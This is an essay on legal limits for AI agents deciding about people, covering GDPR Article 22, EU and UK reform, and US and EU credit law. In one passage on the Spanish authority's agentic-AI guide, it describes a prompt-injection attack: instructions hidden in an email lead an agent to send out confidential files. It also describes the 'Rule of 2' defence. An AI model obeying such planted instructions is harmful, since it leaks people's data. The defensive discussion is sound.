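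*Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (AUSPUBLAW, 2025) describes Nevada's plan to use an AI tool in rulings on unemployment benefits. The tool would read the hearing transcript and the evidence, then recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim. A human referee would sign or revise the ruling, and the time per ruling would fall from three hours to five minutes. The department would investigate the discrepancy whenever a referee revised a ruling, so only disagreeing with the tool would create extra work for the department. The claimant would receive reasons that software had produced, even though a person had signed them.

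Huq was discussing classifiers, which sort people using a fixed set of data and seem unable to respond to an explanation. A newer agent built on a language model can read a letter about a bereavement, ask for the dates and change its recommendation, which provides much of what a hearing needs to catch mistakes. Tasioulas (2024), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, describes access to justice worldwide as dire. A hearing from a machine could be an improvement for people who would otherwise get none.

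Defenders of the rule should specify what role they want the human to play. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, show that lawmakers may want a human to play several different roles. An official might be a patient listener but bad at spotting errors. In the experiment reported in *Putting a human in the loop*, adding a human made people more willing to use an automated system but made its decisions less accurate.

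### What anyone owes to things

The fifth premise contains a claim about duties and a claim about costs. Nobody owes a server an explanation. A hearing would also be of no use to the sacred site, although it might be useful to the people who worship there.

Animals are a harder case. Kant counts every natural being without reason as a thing, which on the usual reading includes animals. An agent controlling the ventilation in a poultry shed would then be acting only on things, so it could switch off the fans without asking anyone, as long as the farmer owned the birds. Anyone who thinks people have duties to animals needs a third category or a different rule.

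The claim about costs is even weaker. Damage to a thing usually wrongs its owner, and losing a principal's own things, such as the bank's market forecasts, can still be very expensive.

Keeping humans in charge of things can also lead to worse results. Huq reports that in 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, under pressure from the community, stopped using a machine-learning tool that was highly effective at finding defective water pipes. The city went back to human choices, which found defective pipes at a far lower rate. The tool's better results seem to support letting AI act autonomously on things, but a decision about where to dig also determines which households get safe water first. The residents therefore had good reason to care who made it, even if crews dug up more sound pipes as a result.

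### Accuracy and respect

The five premises draw on two arguments that are easy to confuse. One is the argument from accuracy, that a human should decide because humans make fewer mistakes. The other is the argument from respect, that people have a claim to a human decision even if the human is no more likely to be right.

Let *h* be the rate of wrong decisions when a human decides, with or without a machine's help, and *m* the rate when a machine decides alone. If all mistakes are equally serious, someone has a claim to a human decision on grounds of accuracy only while *h* is less than *m*. Suppose officers at the imaginary bank would get 5% of 10,000 applications wrong and its agents 3%. Requiring officers to decide would produce 200 extra mistakes, so on grounds of accuracy the agents should decide.

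Huq believes that machines already make fewer errors than people on many of the tasks that both can do. One study of domestic-violence cases estimated that replacing judges' release decisions with machine-led ones could cut repeat offending from 20% to 10%, although critics dispute whether anyone can predict individual violence. Adding human discretion to a formula can also make decisions less consistent. After the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory in 2005, differences between judges' sentences increased sharply, and in some places almost doubled.

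Huq therefore suggests replacing the right to a human decision with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet its industry's common standards. It would also have to respect due process, privacy and equality. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* supports this approach and suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may fade. If accuracy were the only argument for the rule, the case for the rule would weaken with each improvement in the machines, and it may already have failed for some decisions.

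Huq's proposal gives an individual like Taylor less than it first appears to. Huq would look at whether the system that classified her was flawed, and doesn't think a wrong result by itself shows that anyone has wronged her. But Taylor could accept that the system was right about nearly everybody else and still want someone to look at her file. A machine that rechecked her record when she complained would meet part of that demand.

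The argument from respect doesn't depend on whether *h* is less than *m*, so it can still hold as machines improve. But the better machines get, the more human errors it has to justify. At the bank, that would be 200 additional wrong decisions, and an applicant whom an officer wrongly refused might reasonably have preferred the right answer from an agent.

Machines can also do part of what respect requires by giving reasons and responding to new information, and organisations can accept liability. The remaining argument is that certain judgments about a person should come from someone who shares that person's position and is capable of mercy. This argument is strongest when the decision involves blame or moral discretion, as when an employer dismisses someone for dishonesty or a supplier decides whether a family's hardship excuses its debt. It is weaker for a prediction about repayments.

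Huq also considers decisions with an ethical element unsuitable for machines, but for the technical reason that machine learning can't make them now or in the foreseeable future. That reason looks weaker now that language models can discuss moral questions in detail. Anyone who still wants to keep machines from making these decisions will probably need the argument from respect.

That argument still doesn't justify the reservation in full. A claim based on respect belongs to the affected person, who can normally give it up. An applicant who would rather have an agent's answer tonight than an officer's next week isn't disrespected by getting it, but the reservation requires the officer anyway. Respect supports giving applicants a real choice between the two. If the bank offers a human decision only after a three-week wait, it can't assume that every applicant who accepts the agent's decision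 has freely given up the claim.

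## Automated decisions under European and British data protection law

Article 22 of the GDPR lets a company automate some decisions about people, usually on condition that the person affected can ask for a human to review the result. Under the people-or-things rule, a human would make the decision in the first place instead of reviewing it on request.

Rijo (2026) recounts in *Explaining automated decision-making* how a 1995 European directive generalised the 1978 French law and the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, carried the idea forward.

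### The three elements of Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only when there is a decision, the decision is "based solely on automated processing", and it has a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. If any of these conditions is not met, a company can automate the step without breaching Article 22, but the rest of the GDPR still governs its use of personal data.

Boardman and Lölfing write in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings* that the EU's Court of Justice interprets "decision" broadly, to include acts that may affect a person in various ways, even calculating a credit score.

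Article 22 applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In 2017 the Article 29 Working Party, a group of national data protection authorities, wrote that human involvement must be meaningful rather than token. If the bank's loan officer accepts whatever the agent recommends, the refusal is still an automated decision. If the officer reads the file and is free to lend anyway, Article 22 does not apply. The people-or-things rule has a similar standard for a human decision, so a bank that followed it would never need Article 22's exceptions for its loans.

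A legal effect changes someone's rights or contractual status, as when an authority refuses a social benefit or a company cancels a contract. "Similarly significant" effects are harder to define. Recital 71 of the GDPR gives two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, which barely changes the applicant's legal position, and online recruitment without human intervention. (A recital is a paragraph in the preamble to an EU law that guides interpretation but is not binding by itself.)

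Article 22 restricts a decision only if it uses personal data as well as meeting the article's three elements, because the GDPR covers only personal data. An agent can affect thousands of people by changing a fraud threshold or rerouting water between mains, but Article 22 does not restrict these actions if they use no personal data. It may still restrict a later decision to block somebody's payment under the new threshold.

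### What a company may still automate

Even when all three elements are present, a company may let a machine decide on any of three grounds:

- **Contract:** the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person.
- **Law:** EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down its own safeguards.
- **Explicit consent:** the person has expressly agreed to an automated decision.

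A company that relies on contract or consent must at least allow the person to give their side of the case, challenge the outcome and have a human step in. A company may use "special category" data, such as health or ethnicity, in automated decisions only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest.

The Working Party read the article's "right not to be subject to" automated decisions as a prohibition, although the wording could also mean that a company may automate decisions until somebody objects. Boardman and Lölfing report that the Court of Justice also reads it as a prohibition. The bank must therefore have one of the three grounds before its agents refuse anyone, even if no applicant complains.

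Consent is the weakest of the three in practice. Boardman and Lölfing point out that someone who declines an automated credit check will probably suffer for it, for instance by not getting the loan. Consent given under that pressure is invalid because it isn't freely given.

If the bank can show that automated screening is necessary for its loan contracts, its agent may refuse an applicant without human approval, as long as an officer with real authority is available to reconsider. Article 22 requires only human review in this case, whereas the people-or-things rule requires a person to make the decision. A review can come too late if the electricity supplier's agent disconnects a family on a Friday evening. The GDPR generally gives companies up to a month to respond to requests for review, and Article 22 sets no shorter limit for decisions that cause immediate harm.

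### When a score is already the decision

A lender can try to avoid Article 22 by having another company calculate the score it uses to refuse a loan. Each company can then say that it did not make an automated decision, the scoring company because it only supplied information and the lender because an employee sent the letter.

The Court of Justice rejected the scoring company's half of this argument on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, collects financial records and sells lenders a score predicting whether each person will repay. A lender refused credit to a woman identified as OQ after receiving information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some of it. SCHUFA supplied data but would not reveal how it had calculated her score, calling its method a trade secret. A data protection authority rejected her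 complaint, and she appealed to a German court, which asked the Court of Justice whether the scoring itself came under Article 22.

The EU Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on the score. According to the German court, a low score led banks to refuse the loan in nearly every case, which left them little to decide.

The court also wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If Article 22 did not cover SCHUFA, it would not have to explain the logic behind the score. The lender would have to explain its refusal but would probably not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, so OQ might get no useful explanation from either company.

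The scope of the judgment is disputed. Hamburg's data protection authority believes it applies more generally to AI systems that support decisions. Boardman and Lölfing call such readings an overstatement, because the judgment concerns scores that carry heavy weight and would not cover a score that is only one of several factors. They also question the court's premise, since credit bureaus typically tell lenders in their contracts not to rely on the score alone.

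How lenders use the score seems a better guide than the wording of their contracts. If a bank refuses nearly everyone below a certain number, a clause requiring it to consider other factors changes nothing for the applicant. But Boardman and Lölfing are right that the test is hard to apply. Suppose a bureau sells the same score to two banks, one of which refuses low scorers automatically while the other reads every file. The bureau has made automated decisions only about the first bank's applicants, although it did the same thing for both banks. It has to find out how its customers use its scores to know whether it is complying with the law.

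The judgment therefore supports counting an agent's indirect effects on a person until someone else makes an independent choice.

### What the company has to explain

Because people can't contest a decision they don't understand, other articles of the GDPR require companies to disclose that they make automated decisions and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved". On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) that this means explaining the procedure and principles the company actually applied. A company that believes a full answer would reveal a trade secret must put that claim before the authority or court rather than refuse to answer, as SCHUFA did with OQ. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied the ruling in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

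"Actually applied" is a demanding standard for an agent built on a language model. A traditional scoring model has a fixed formula, so its owner can say which inputs lowered the score. An agent that reads payslips and letters may weigh them differently from one run to the next. If the bank later asks the agent to explain a refusal, the explanation can be plausible but wrong. To comply, the bank would probably need to record the evidence and instructions the agent used at the time, and might have to limit the agent to criteria the bank had set in advance.

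Companies can be fined for failing to explain automated decisions. On 30 September 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company 492,000 euros, according to the blog datenschutz-notizen. The company had rejected credit card applications without human intervention and answered with boilerplate when applicants asked why. The fine was for the poor explanations and did not establish that the company had to put a human in charge of the applications.

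In August 2026 the Dutch authority imposed a much larger fine on Uber, which plans to appeal. Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026) reports that Uber's systems automatically suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, without properly informing them or providing adequate human review. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said such decisions "should first have been reviewed by a human". The standard she describes is close to the people-or-things rule and stricter than Article 22, which accepts a review afterwards when the contract or consent exception applies.

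### Why the supplier could automate and the credit bureau could not

An Austrian case from September 2025 shows that it matters who relies on the exception. A consumer applied online to an energy supplier, Unsere Wasserkraft. According to datenschutz-notizen, the supplier confirmed the application and then rejected it within about a minute. The Austrian data protection authority found that no human had been involved. The supplier's software had used a risk score from the credit bureau KSV1870 as a decisive criterion.

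Following the SCHUFA judgment, the authority found that the bureau had made an automated decision by producing the score, and that the supplier had made another by rejecting the application. It accepted the supplier's automated decision but prohibited the bureau's.

The contract exception covered the supplier because the consumer was trying to enter into a contract with it, and the authority accepted that automated screening was necessary for that purpose. Screening can be necessary for a contract even when it leads to a rejection, because the supplier cannot know which applicants it will accept until the screening has run. KSV1870 had no contract with the consumer, no law authorised its decision, and the consumer had not consented. It may no longer use the consumer's data to calculate scores for automated decisions unless the consumer agrees. Both companies had also failed to tell the consumer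 enough about what they were doing, and the supplier received a reprimand for this.

The wording of Article 22 gives KSV1870's position some support, because it refers to a contract between the person and "a data controller", meaning an organisation that determines why and how to process personal data. The supplier is a data controller, so the bureau could argue that its score was necessary for the supplier's contract. After the SCHUFA judgment, Boardman and Lölfing thought somebody might make this kind of argument. The Austrian authority did not accept that the exception covered the bureau. Its reading fits the purpose of the safeguards better, because a consumer who has dealt only with an energy supplier may not know that the bureau exists, and so is unlikely to ask it for human intervention.

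Credit agencies also share scores often enough for this to matter in practice. The privacy organisation noyb, which initiated the KSV1870 complaints, coordinated data requests by 2,440 people to another credit agency, CRIF. The replies showed that CRIF had passed on more than 28,000 scores, or over 11 per person on average. Not every score will have determined an outcome, but each could have been an automated decision the person never heard about.

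For anyone designing limits on agents, the Austrian result is odd because it doesn't depend on how the decision affected the consumer. There was one application and one rejection, and the supplier's decision was lawful because of the supplier's relationship with the consumer. The people-or-things rule would have required a human in either case. The supplier may continue its automatic screening, but it needs this consumer's consent to use KSV1870's score in it.

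### The European reform as of December 2026

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and several other laws. Article 22 of the GDPR is currently worded as a right with three exceptions. The proposal would reword it to allow companies to make automated decisions about people only on one of those three grounds. Logically this changes little, because both wordings rule out the same decisions. It could still influence judges, who tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly.

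The Commission's proposed change to the contract exception matters more. The exception would apply even if a human could have made the decision. At present, a consumer can argue that automation isn't "necessary" for a contract if an employee could have assessed the application. Banks decided loans for centuries without computers, so the current exception covers very little lending if that argument succeeds, but could cover most of it if the argument fails.

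The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor adopted a joint opinion on the package in February 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that they opposed the Commission's narrower definition of personal data. The definition matters indirectly for Article 22, because the article can't protect people whose data no longer counts as personal.

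The member states then worked through compromise drafts in the Council of the EU. In March, *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, welcomed the first draft and reported that the proposal to weaken Article 22 was no longer in the text. That relief looks premature given a later draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), dated 21 May. This draft restores the language of a right not to be subject to automated decisions and keeps the safeguards. But recital 38 retains the Commission's central point about contracts, that the possibility of a human decision "does not prevent the controller from taking the decision by solely automated processing".

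The same recital adds that a company with several equally effective automated methods should use the least intrusive one. This comparison covers only automated methods, so a company would not have to consider whether an employee could do the job equally well with less intrusion. Because a recital only guides interpretation, consumers would have a stronger position if the point about contracts stayed in the recital than if it became part of Article 22 itself.

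The Council took several more months to agree. AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* reports that it took the package off its agenda in late June after Germany and seven other states asked for more time. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that ambassadors failed to reach an agreement on 7 October but reached one on 21 October. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) adds that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it.

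The October position's effect on Article 22 has attracted little attention. White's account covers personal data, AI training, cookies and the reporting of security incidents, but does not mention automated decisions. The late changes that Rijo describes concern trade secrets and a future report on whether small companies' obligations are proportionate. The May draft is therefore a reasonable guide to what the member states want for Article 22, though negotiators may have changed its wording since.

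None of this is law yet, so the existing Article 22 continues to apply. The Council and the European Parliament can begin negotiations only when Parliament has adopted a position. Members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, and Rudl expects a position in February 2027. A Council of the EU note from June 2026 records that EU leaders had called for agreement before the end of 2026, a deadline that can no longer be met.

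If the contract provision survives, companies like Unsere Wasserkraft could automate their screening without having to show that no employee was able to do it. The provision would help KSV1870 less, because it would still have no contract with the consumer. The reform would therefore move European law further from the people-or-things rule for banks and suppliers that deal with customers directly, but would leave much of the restriction on companies like KSV1870.

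### The British alternative

The United Kingdom has already relaxed its rules further. It kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. A company may now make significant automated decisions without first finding an exception, as long as it informs people about those decisions and enables them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use special category data.

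The Act treats a decision as solely automated if it involves no meaningful human involvement, so British banks, like European ones, must work out what counts as meaningful. The answer matters less in Britain, where a finding that the loan officer merely rubber-stamped a refusal normally means that the bank owes the applicant the safeguards. In the EU, the same finding can make the refusal unlawful.

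| | People-or-things rule | GDPR, Article 22 | UK law since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May an agent refuse a loan alone? | No | Only on grounds of contract, law or explicit consent | Yes, with safeguards |
| When does a human become involved? | Before the refusal | Usually afterwards, if the applicant asks | Afterwards, if the applicant asks |
| What if the decision uses health data? | A human must decide, as in any other case | Only with explicit consent or for substantial public interest | Tighter limits apply |
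| May an agent restart a server? | Yes | Not covered | Not covered |

Most of the remaining restrictions in British law depend on the type of data used, which is a poor measure of how much a decision matters. If the electricity supplier's agent uses only billing records to disconnect a family, the more permissive rules apply. If it instead postpones the disconnection because a letter mentions that someone in the house depends on a ventilator, it has used health data, and the stricter rules may apply even though this decision is kinder to the family. European law has the same problem, but its general restriction also covers the disconnection.

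A defender of the people-or-things rule could still accept much of the British approach, since a prompt review can provide an explanation and a hearing. But the affected person has to request that review. Someone who is ill, speaks little English or assumes the computer must be right will probably not ask, and under British law the automated decision then stands without any human having considered it.

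### When an agent's step becomes a decision

Article 22 was written when automated decisions mostly meant comparing a score with a threshold. An AI agent takes many steps, and someone has to work out which of them count as automated decisions under the article. The fullest official attempt to do so is *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a guide from the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD).

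The guide treats an agent as one means of processing personal data. The same agent can serve several purposes, and a single purpose can involve agents, ordinary software and employees. The company therefore has to assess whether Article 22 covers what the agent does in each process, rather than whether it covers the agent as a whole, much as the people-or-things rule applies to each action separately.

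A step counts only if its effects on a person are significant enough to deserve attention. Under the criteria the guide takes from the Working Party, the decision must have the potential to significantly affect someone's circumstances, behaviour or choices, to have a prolonged or permanent impact, or, in the most extreme cases, to exclude people or discriminate against them. Potential is enough, so the bank can't wait to see whether a refusal did any harm before deciding whether the step counts.

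The bank's loan agent reads an applicant's payslips, emails the applicant to ask for a missing one, calculates what the applicant can afford and issues a refusal. Reading the payslips uses personal data but involves no decision. Asking for a missing document is unlikely to affect the applicant significantly, whereas the refusal plainly does. The calculation is harder to classify, but the SCHUFA judgment suggests that it is already the decision if a low result nearly always leads to a refusal. Splitting the work between two agents would not help the bank, because a second agent that acts on the first one's figure adds no human involvement.

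Buying the calculation from another company could make matters worse. If that company decides how to use the applicant's data, it may be in KSV1870's position, making automated decisions about people with whom it has no contract. If it only follows the bank's instructions, the bank remains mainly responsible. Companies that sell ready-made agents for credit checks will therefore want to know which role they have.

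The guide also warns about automated actions that Article 22 doesn't reach. An agent with access to email might send one customer's records to another, which would violate the first customer's privacy even though nobody had made a decision about either of them. Although the AEPD's concern is people, it recommends managing such risks in the design of the system, in particular by making certain actions reversible. The threats it lists include high-impact or irreversible actions that affect people, such as deleting somebody's data from an organisation's systems. The bank's lost proofs of repayment would fit that description.

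The guide also describes a security limit called the "Rule of 2", which software engineers first developed for web browsers and others later adapted to agents. An agent should not combine unchecked input, access to sensitive information, and the ability to act automatically. The guide's example is an agent that answers email. Anyone can write to it, so an attacker could hide instructions in a message and have the agent send back confidential files. If the agent must read unchecked messages and see sensitive data, a human has to supervise every action that has an effect inside or outside the organisation.

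For the electricity supplier, the Rule of 2 would sometimes be stricter than the people-or-things rule. An account agent that reads customers' emails and can see their bills could not restart a server without supervision, even though the restart affects only a thing. In other cases the Rule of 2 would be much looser. An agent that received only checked data could refuse a loan without breaking it, because it was not meant to protect applicants from unfair refusals. The AEPD presents the rule as a minimum for cybersecurity and leaves the company's other duties in place.

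The guide also does not treat human supervision as a complete solution. It counts shifting all responsibility to the user or to human supervision as a threat, along with automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. When a person has to sign a decision, it suggests hiding some details that identify the individual, to reduce bias. This would help an applicant whom an officer might judge by their surname, but an applicant who wanted the officer to consider their particular circumstances would welcome it less.

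The guide leaves out agents in organisations that don't process personal data, such as agents that look for anomalies in stock market data. This resembles the half of the people-or-things rule that leaves things to machines, but these agents are outside data protection law rather than permitted by it, and other laws, such as the EU's AI Act, may still apply. The boundary is also in a different place, since the GDPR covers a server full of customer records even when an agent is only restarting the machine, though it doesn't cover the bank's market forecasts.

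## Credit law: reasons for a refusal and the right to human review

In the United States, a bank may let a machine refuse a loan without human involvement, but it must give the applicant reasons, and the applicant can dispute errors in the credit record behind them. The EU's new credit law adds a right to have a human review the decision. Both are weaker than the people-or-things rule, under which a loan officer would decide before the applicant was told the outcome.

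### Reasons and corrections in the United States

Two federal statutes govern most refusals. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race and sex, and requires them to give reasons when they turn someone down. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) regulates credit bureaus and the companies that use their reports. Both statutes impose duties on a company that takes an "adverse action", which in credit usually means refusing an application or worsening someone's terms.

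Regulation B, which implements the ECOA, requires the lender's reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones. CUInsight's *Fair lending obligations and decision-making algorithms* quotes the passage that bars a lender from telling applicants only that they "failed to achieve a qualifying score". The lender must identify what lowered the score.

One method that the regulation's official commentary accepts is to compare the applicant with people who only just passed. Suppose the imaginary bank requires 200 points and scores an applicant, Ana, on three factors:

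| Factor | Average among those who just passed | Ana | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 80 | 30 | −50 |
| Time in current job | 50 | 35 | −15 |
| Income | 70 | 75 | +5 |
| **Total** | **200** | **140** | **−60** |

Ana's credit history hurt her application most, followed by her short time in the job. The bank would have to name the problem in her history, such as a reported default. According to the commentary, as quoted by the credit bureaus' trade association, CDIA, the bank must give the actual reasons even if she may not see how they relate to repayment. Working out how much each factor counted is easy with a fixed scorecard and much harder with an agent built on a language model, but Regulation B makes no exception for such an agent.

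The FCRA's notice duty extends beyond lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes Regulation B, explains in *Circular 2023-03* (2023) that the duty applies to anyone who takes an adverse action based even partly on a consumer report, including employers, landlords and insurers. The notice must identify the company that supplied the report and explain how to get a free copy and dispute mistakes. A background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor when she applied for housing assistance. Someone in her position would at least learn from the notice where to look for the error.

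Closing an existing account or worsening its terms can also be an adverse action, provided the change does not affect "all or substantially all of a class" of the lender's accounts (quoted by the law firm Venable, 2023). An agent that halves one customer's credit limit therefore triggers a duty to give reasons, but it may not if it halves the limit for a whole class of customers.

None of these duties depends on who or what made the decision. The bank must give Ana the same explanation whether an officer or an agent refuses her loan. Under the people-or-things rule, by contrast, the bank has done enough once an officer has properly considered her file, even if nobody tells her why she was refused.

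### The CFPB's retreat

The CFPB issued two circulars applying these requirements to algorithms. The first, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), confirmed that lenders had to give specific reasons even when they used models too complex for them to understand. Under the second, from 2023, lenders could rely on the checklist in Regulation B's sample refusal notice only if the reasons they ticked were specific and were the principal reasons for the refusal. JD Supra describes the checklist as 23 reasons plus an open-ended one.

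The agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that it also withdrew guidance that day on investigating disputed credit reports and on worsening the terms of existing credit. The circulars only interpreted the duty to give reasons, which remains in Regulation B. But lenders no longer have a clear warning that using a complicated model doesn't excuse them from giving reasons. Applicants may also doubt how energetically the agency will enforce a duty it no longer explains.

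A change to Regulation B itself has gone further. In a final rule published on 22 April 2026 and effective from 21 July, the CFPB asserts that the ECOA does not cover disparate impact. NCLC, a consumer law organisation that opposes the change, defines this as liability for practices that are neutral on their face but adversely affect people in a protected class. The Act prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" certain characteristics, and the agency argues that this phrase does not refer to an action's effects (KPMG, 2026).

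Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* calls this the first time in nearly 50 years that the agency has taken such a position. It adds that the agency adopted the rule as proposed after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. Another law firm's summary, Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, cautions that courts may disagree with the agency. An applicant can still sue under the Act and ask a judge to interpret it differently.

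The change matters particularly for decisions made by machines, because these can have unequal results that nobody intended. Suppose the bank's agent marks down everyone with less than two years in their current job, and therefore refuses 30% of women and 20% of men with similar repayment records. Ana's notice would correctly mention her short time in the job, and her file would contain no errors, but neither would include information about the other applicants. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026) reports that the CFPB will no longer use the statistical analyses that reveal such patterns.

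Requiring a loan officer to decide each case wouldn't reveal the pattern either. An officer sees one file at a time and may think that two years in a job is a sensible requirement. To find the pattern, somebody has to compare the results for thousands of applicants.

### The European right to human intervention

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), the new Consumer Credit Directive, covers consumer loans other than mortgages. Article 18 gives consumers a right to "human intervention" by the lender whenever the assessment of their creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data. It defines that intervention as three rights:

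- to get a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision;
- to put their own point of view to the lender;
- to request a review of both the assessment and the decision about the loan.

This right applies more often than Article 22 of the GDPR, because it doesn't require the decision to be based solely on automated processing. A bank that strictly followed the people-or-things rule would therefore still owe applicants a review whenever software had helped to assess them. The proposed loosening of Article 22 wouldn't remove this right, which belongs to a separate law.

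Article 18 lets consumers "request and obtain" an explanation but only "request" a review, so a bank might argue that it has to accept the request but not act on it. A bank might also run its agent a second time and call that a review. Both readings conflict with the rest of the article, which entitles the consumer to *obtain* human intervention and refers elsewhere to a "right to human assessment". But the article sets no deadline for the review and does not specify how much authority or time the reviewer must have. A recital in the text issued by the Council of the European Union adds that a review need not lead to a loan.

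The directive required EU countries to apply their new national laws from 20 November 2026, and some did. Demokraatti's *Velaksi ostaminen muuttui nyt* (2026) reports that lenders' new duties began that day in Finland, and Handelsverband's *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026) names the Consumer Credit Act 2026 as Austria's implementing law. Spain missed the date, according to Qué!'s *Ley de crédito al consumo* (2026). On 1 October the European Commission gave Portugal and 15 other late members two months to finish writing the directive into national law, according to Jornal Económico's *Bruxelas dá dois meses a Portugal e outros 15 membros para transpôr* (2026).

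The delay affects applicants because a directive is an instruction to governments. Until a country passes its own law, a consumer there generally can't enforce the directive against a private bank. Article 22 of the GDPR applies without a national law, so it protects a Spanish applicant in the meantime, but only if the decision was fully automated.

### One refused application in two legal systems

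Suppose Ana's reported default belongs to someone else with the same name. Without it, she would get 95 points for her credit history instead of 30. Her total would be 205, and she would pass.

If the bank is American, its AI agent may read Ana's credit report, calculate her score and refuse her without an officer's approval. The bank normally has 30 days from receiving her completed application to notify her. The notice either gives the reasons or explains that she can ask for them, and it identifies the credit bureau. Ana orders the free report, sees a default she doesn't recognise and disputes it. The bureau must then investigate, generally within 30 days, and delete or correct any information it can't verify. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) does not require that a person do this work.

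The bureau can correct Ana's record, but it can't give her the loan. Neither statute requires the bank to reopen her application, so she will probably have to apply again. When she does, the agent scores her at 205 and approves her. The mistake has then been fixed, perhaps two months after her first application, and possibly no person at either company has ever considered her case.

If the bank is in an EU country that has implemented the directive, the agent may still refuse her on its own, provided one of Article 22's exceptions applies. It may not use health data or information from social networks, and it may not rely only on her credit history. The bank must tell her "without delay" that it has rejected her, that the assessment was automated, and how she can contest it and get a human assessment. Since it consulted a credit database, it must also give her the result and identify the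 database and the categories of data it considered. The bank has to give her the fuller explanation only if she asks for it.

When Ana asks for a review, the bank itself has to reconsider its decision. Its reviewer can disregard the default, recalculate the score and grant the loan without making her start over. She may still need to get the database corrected, or the next lender will find the same default.

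The two systems differ more when the record is accurate. Suppose the default really was Ana's, from the months after her husband died. In the United States, the bureau has nothing to correct, and neither statute requires anyone at the bank to listen to her. The European reviewer must let her explain, and might then give the default less weight.

Article 18, however, limits the reviewer's discretion. A lender may grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to meet the repayments, so the reviewer can change the prediction but can't lend to Ana out of sympathy while still expecting her to default. Lenders have more room for mercy once somebody is already in debt. Under the directive's recitals, they should consider a borrower's individual circumstances before they enforce a debt, and could offer measures such as a payment holiday or partial forgiveness.

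### What reasons can replace

Credit law shows that people can have substantial protection even when no human makes the decision. In both countries, Ana could deal with the false default because she was given the reasons for the refusal and could have the error corrected, and the American process didn't require anyone at the bank to be involved. An officer reading the same credit report might have missed the mistake, because only Ana knew that the default wasn't hers.

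Reviewing only the refusals that applicants contest also takes officers much less time than reviewing every application. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 applications and its agents refuse 3,000, 150 of them by mistake. If a tenth of the refused applicants ask for a review, officers read 300 files instead of 10,000. But if those refused by mistake are no more likely to ask than the others, officers see only about 15 of the 150 mistakes.

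Good reasons should improve that figure, since an applicant who reads about a default they never had will know that something is wrong. This is an argument for including the reasons in the refusal, as American lenders often do, rather than waiting for the applicant to request them. Reasons help less when the mistake is one of judgment. An applicant who reads "short time in current job" can confirm that it is true but cannot tell whether the bank gave it too much weight.

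### Refusing and approving

Both legal systems also treat a refusal differently from an approval. American lenders must give reasons only when they turn someone down or make their terms worse. Regulation B does not count a smaller loan than requested as an adverse action if the applicant accepts it, so the lender may not have to explain that offer. Under the people-or-things rule, a human has to make all of these decisions, because each affects the applicant's rights.

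Approving a loan can also harm the borrower. Suppose Ana earns €2,000 a month, needs €1,750 to live on, and gets a loan with monthly repayments of €350. She is €100 short every month, so she may miss the rent or borrow again to cover the first loan. A refusal would have disappointed her but probably left her better off.

The European directive addresses this danger by requiring lenders to assess creditworthiness in the consumer's interest and forbidding the loan if she is unlikely to be able to repay it. A good assessment does not oblige the bank to lend. Lenders must also reassess a borrower before significantly increasing the total amount of a loan, and may not grant credit that nobody requested, such as a pre-approved card sent through the post. According to Demokraatti, Finland's consumer authority says the stricter rules are meant to reduce irresponsible lending and excessive debt. They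 generally require a check even on interest-free credit, because paying later can make it harder for people to keep track of their finances. Handelsverband, which represents Austrian retailers, supports protecting consumers from excessive debt but objects to the paperwork and the loss of freedom in how people pay.

American law is less consistent. Federal rules on mortgages and credit cards require lenders to consider a borrower's ability to pay. The ECOA has no such requirement, and there may be no comparable federal test for an ordinary personal loan.

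It makes sense to treat refusals and approvals differently because a refused applicant knows about the refusal and has a motive to object, so review on request can work. A borrower who got the loan they wanted is unlikely to ask for a review, and by the time they discover that they can't afford it, they may have spent the money. EU borrowers can normally withdraw within 14 days without giving a reason, but they have to return the money. Protection against a harmful approval therefore has to come before the loan is made, while much of the protection against a wrongful refusal can come after the decision.

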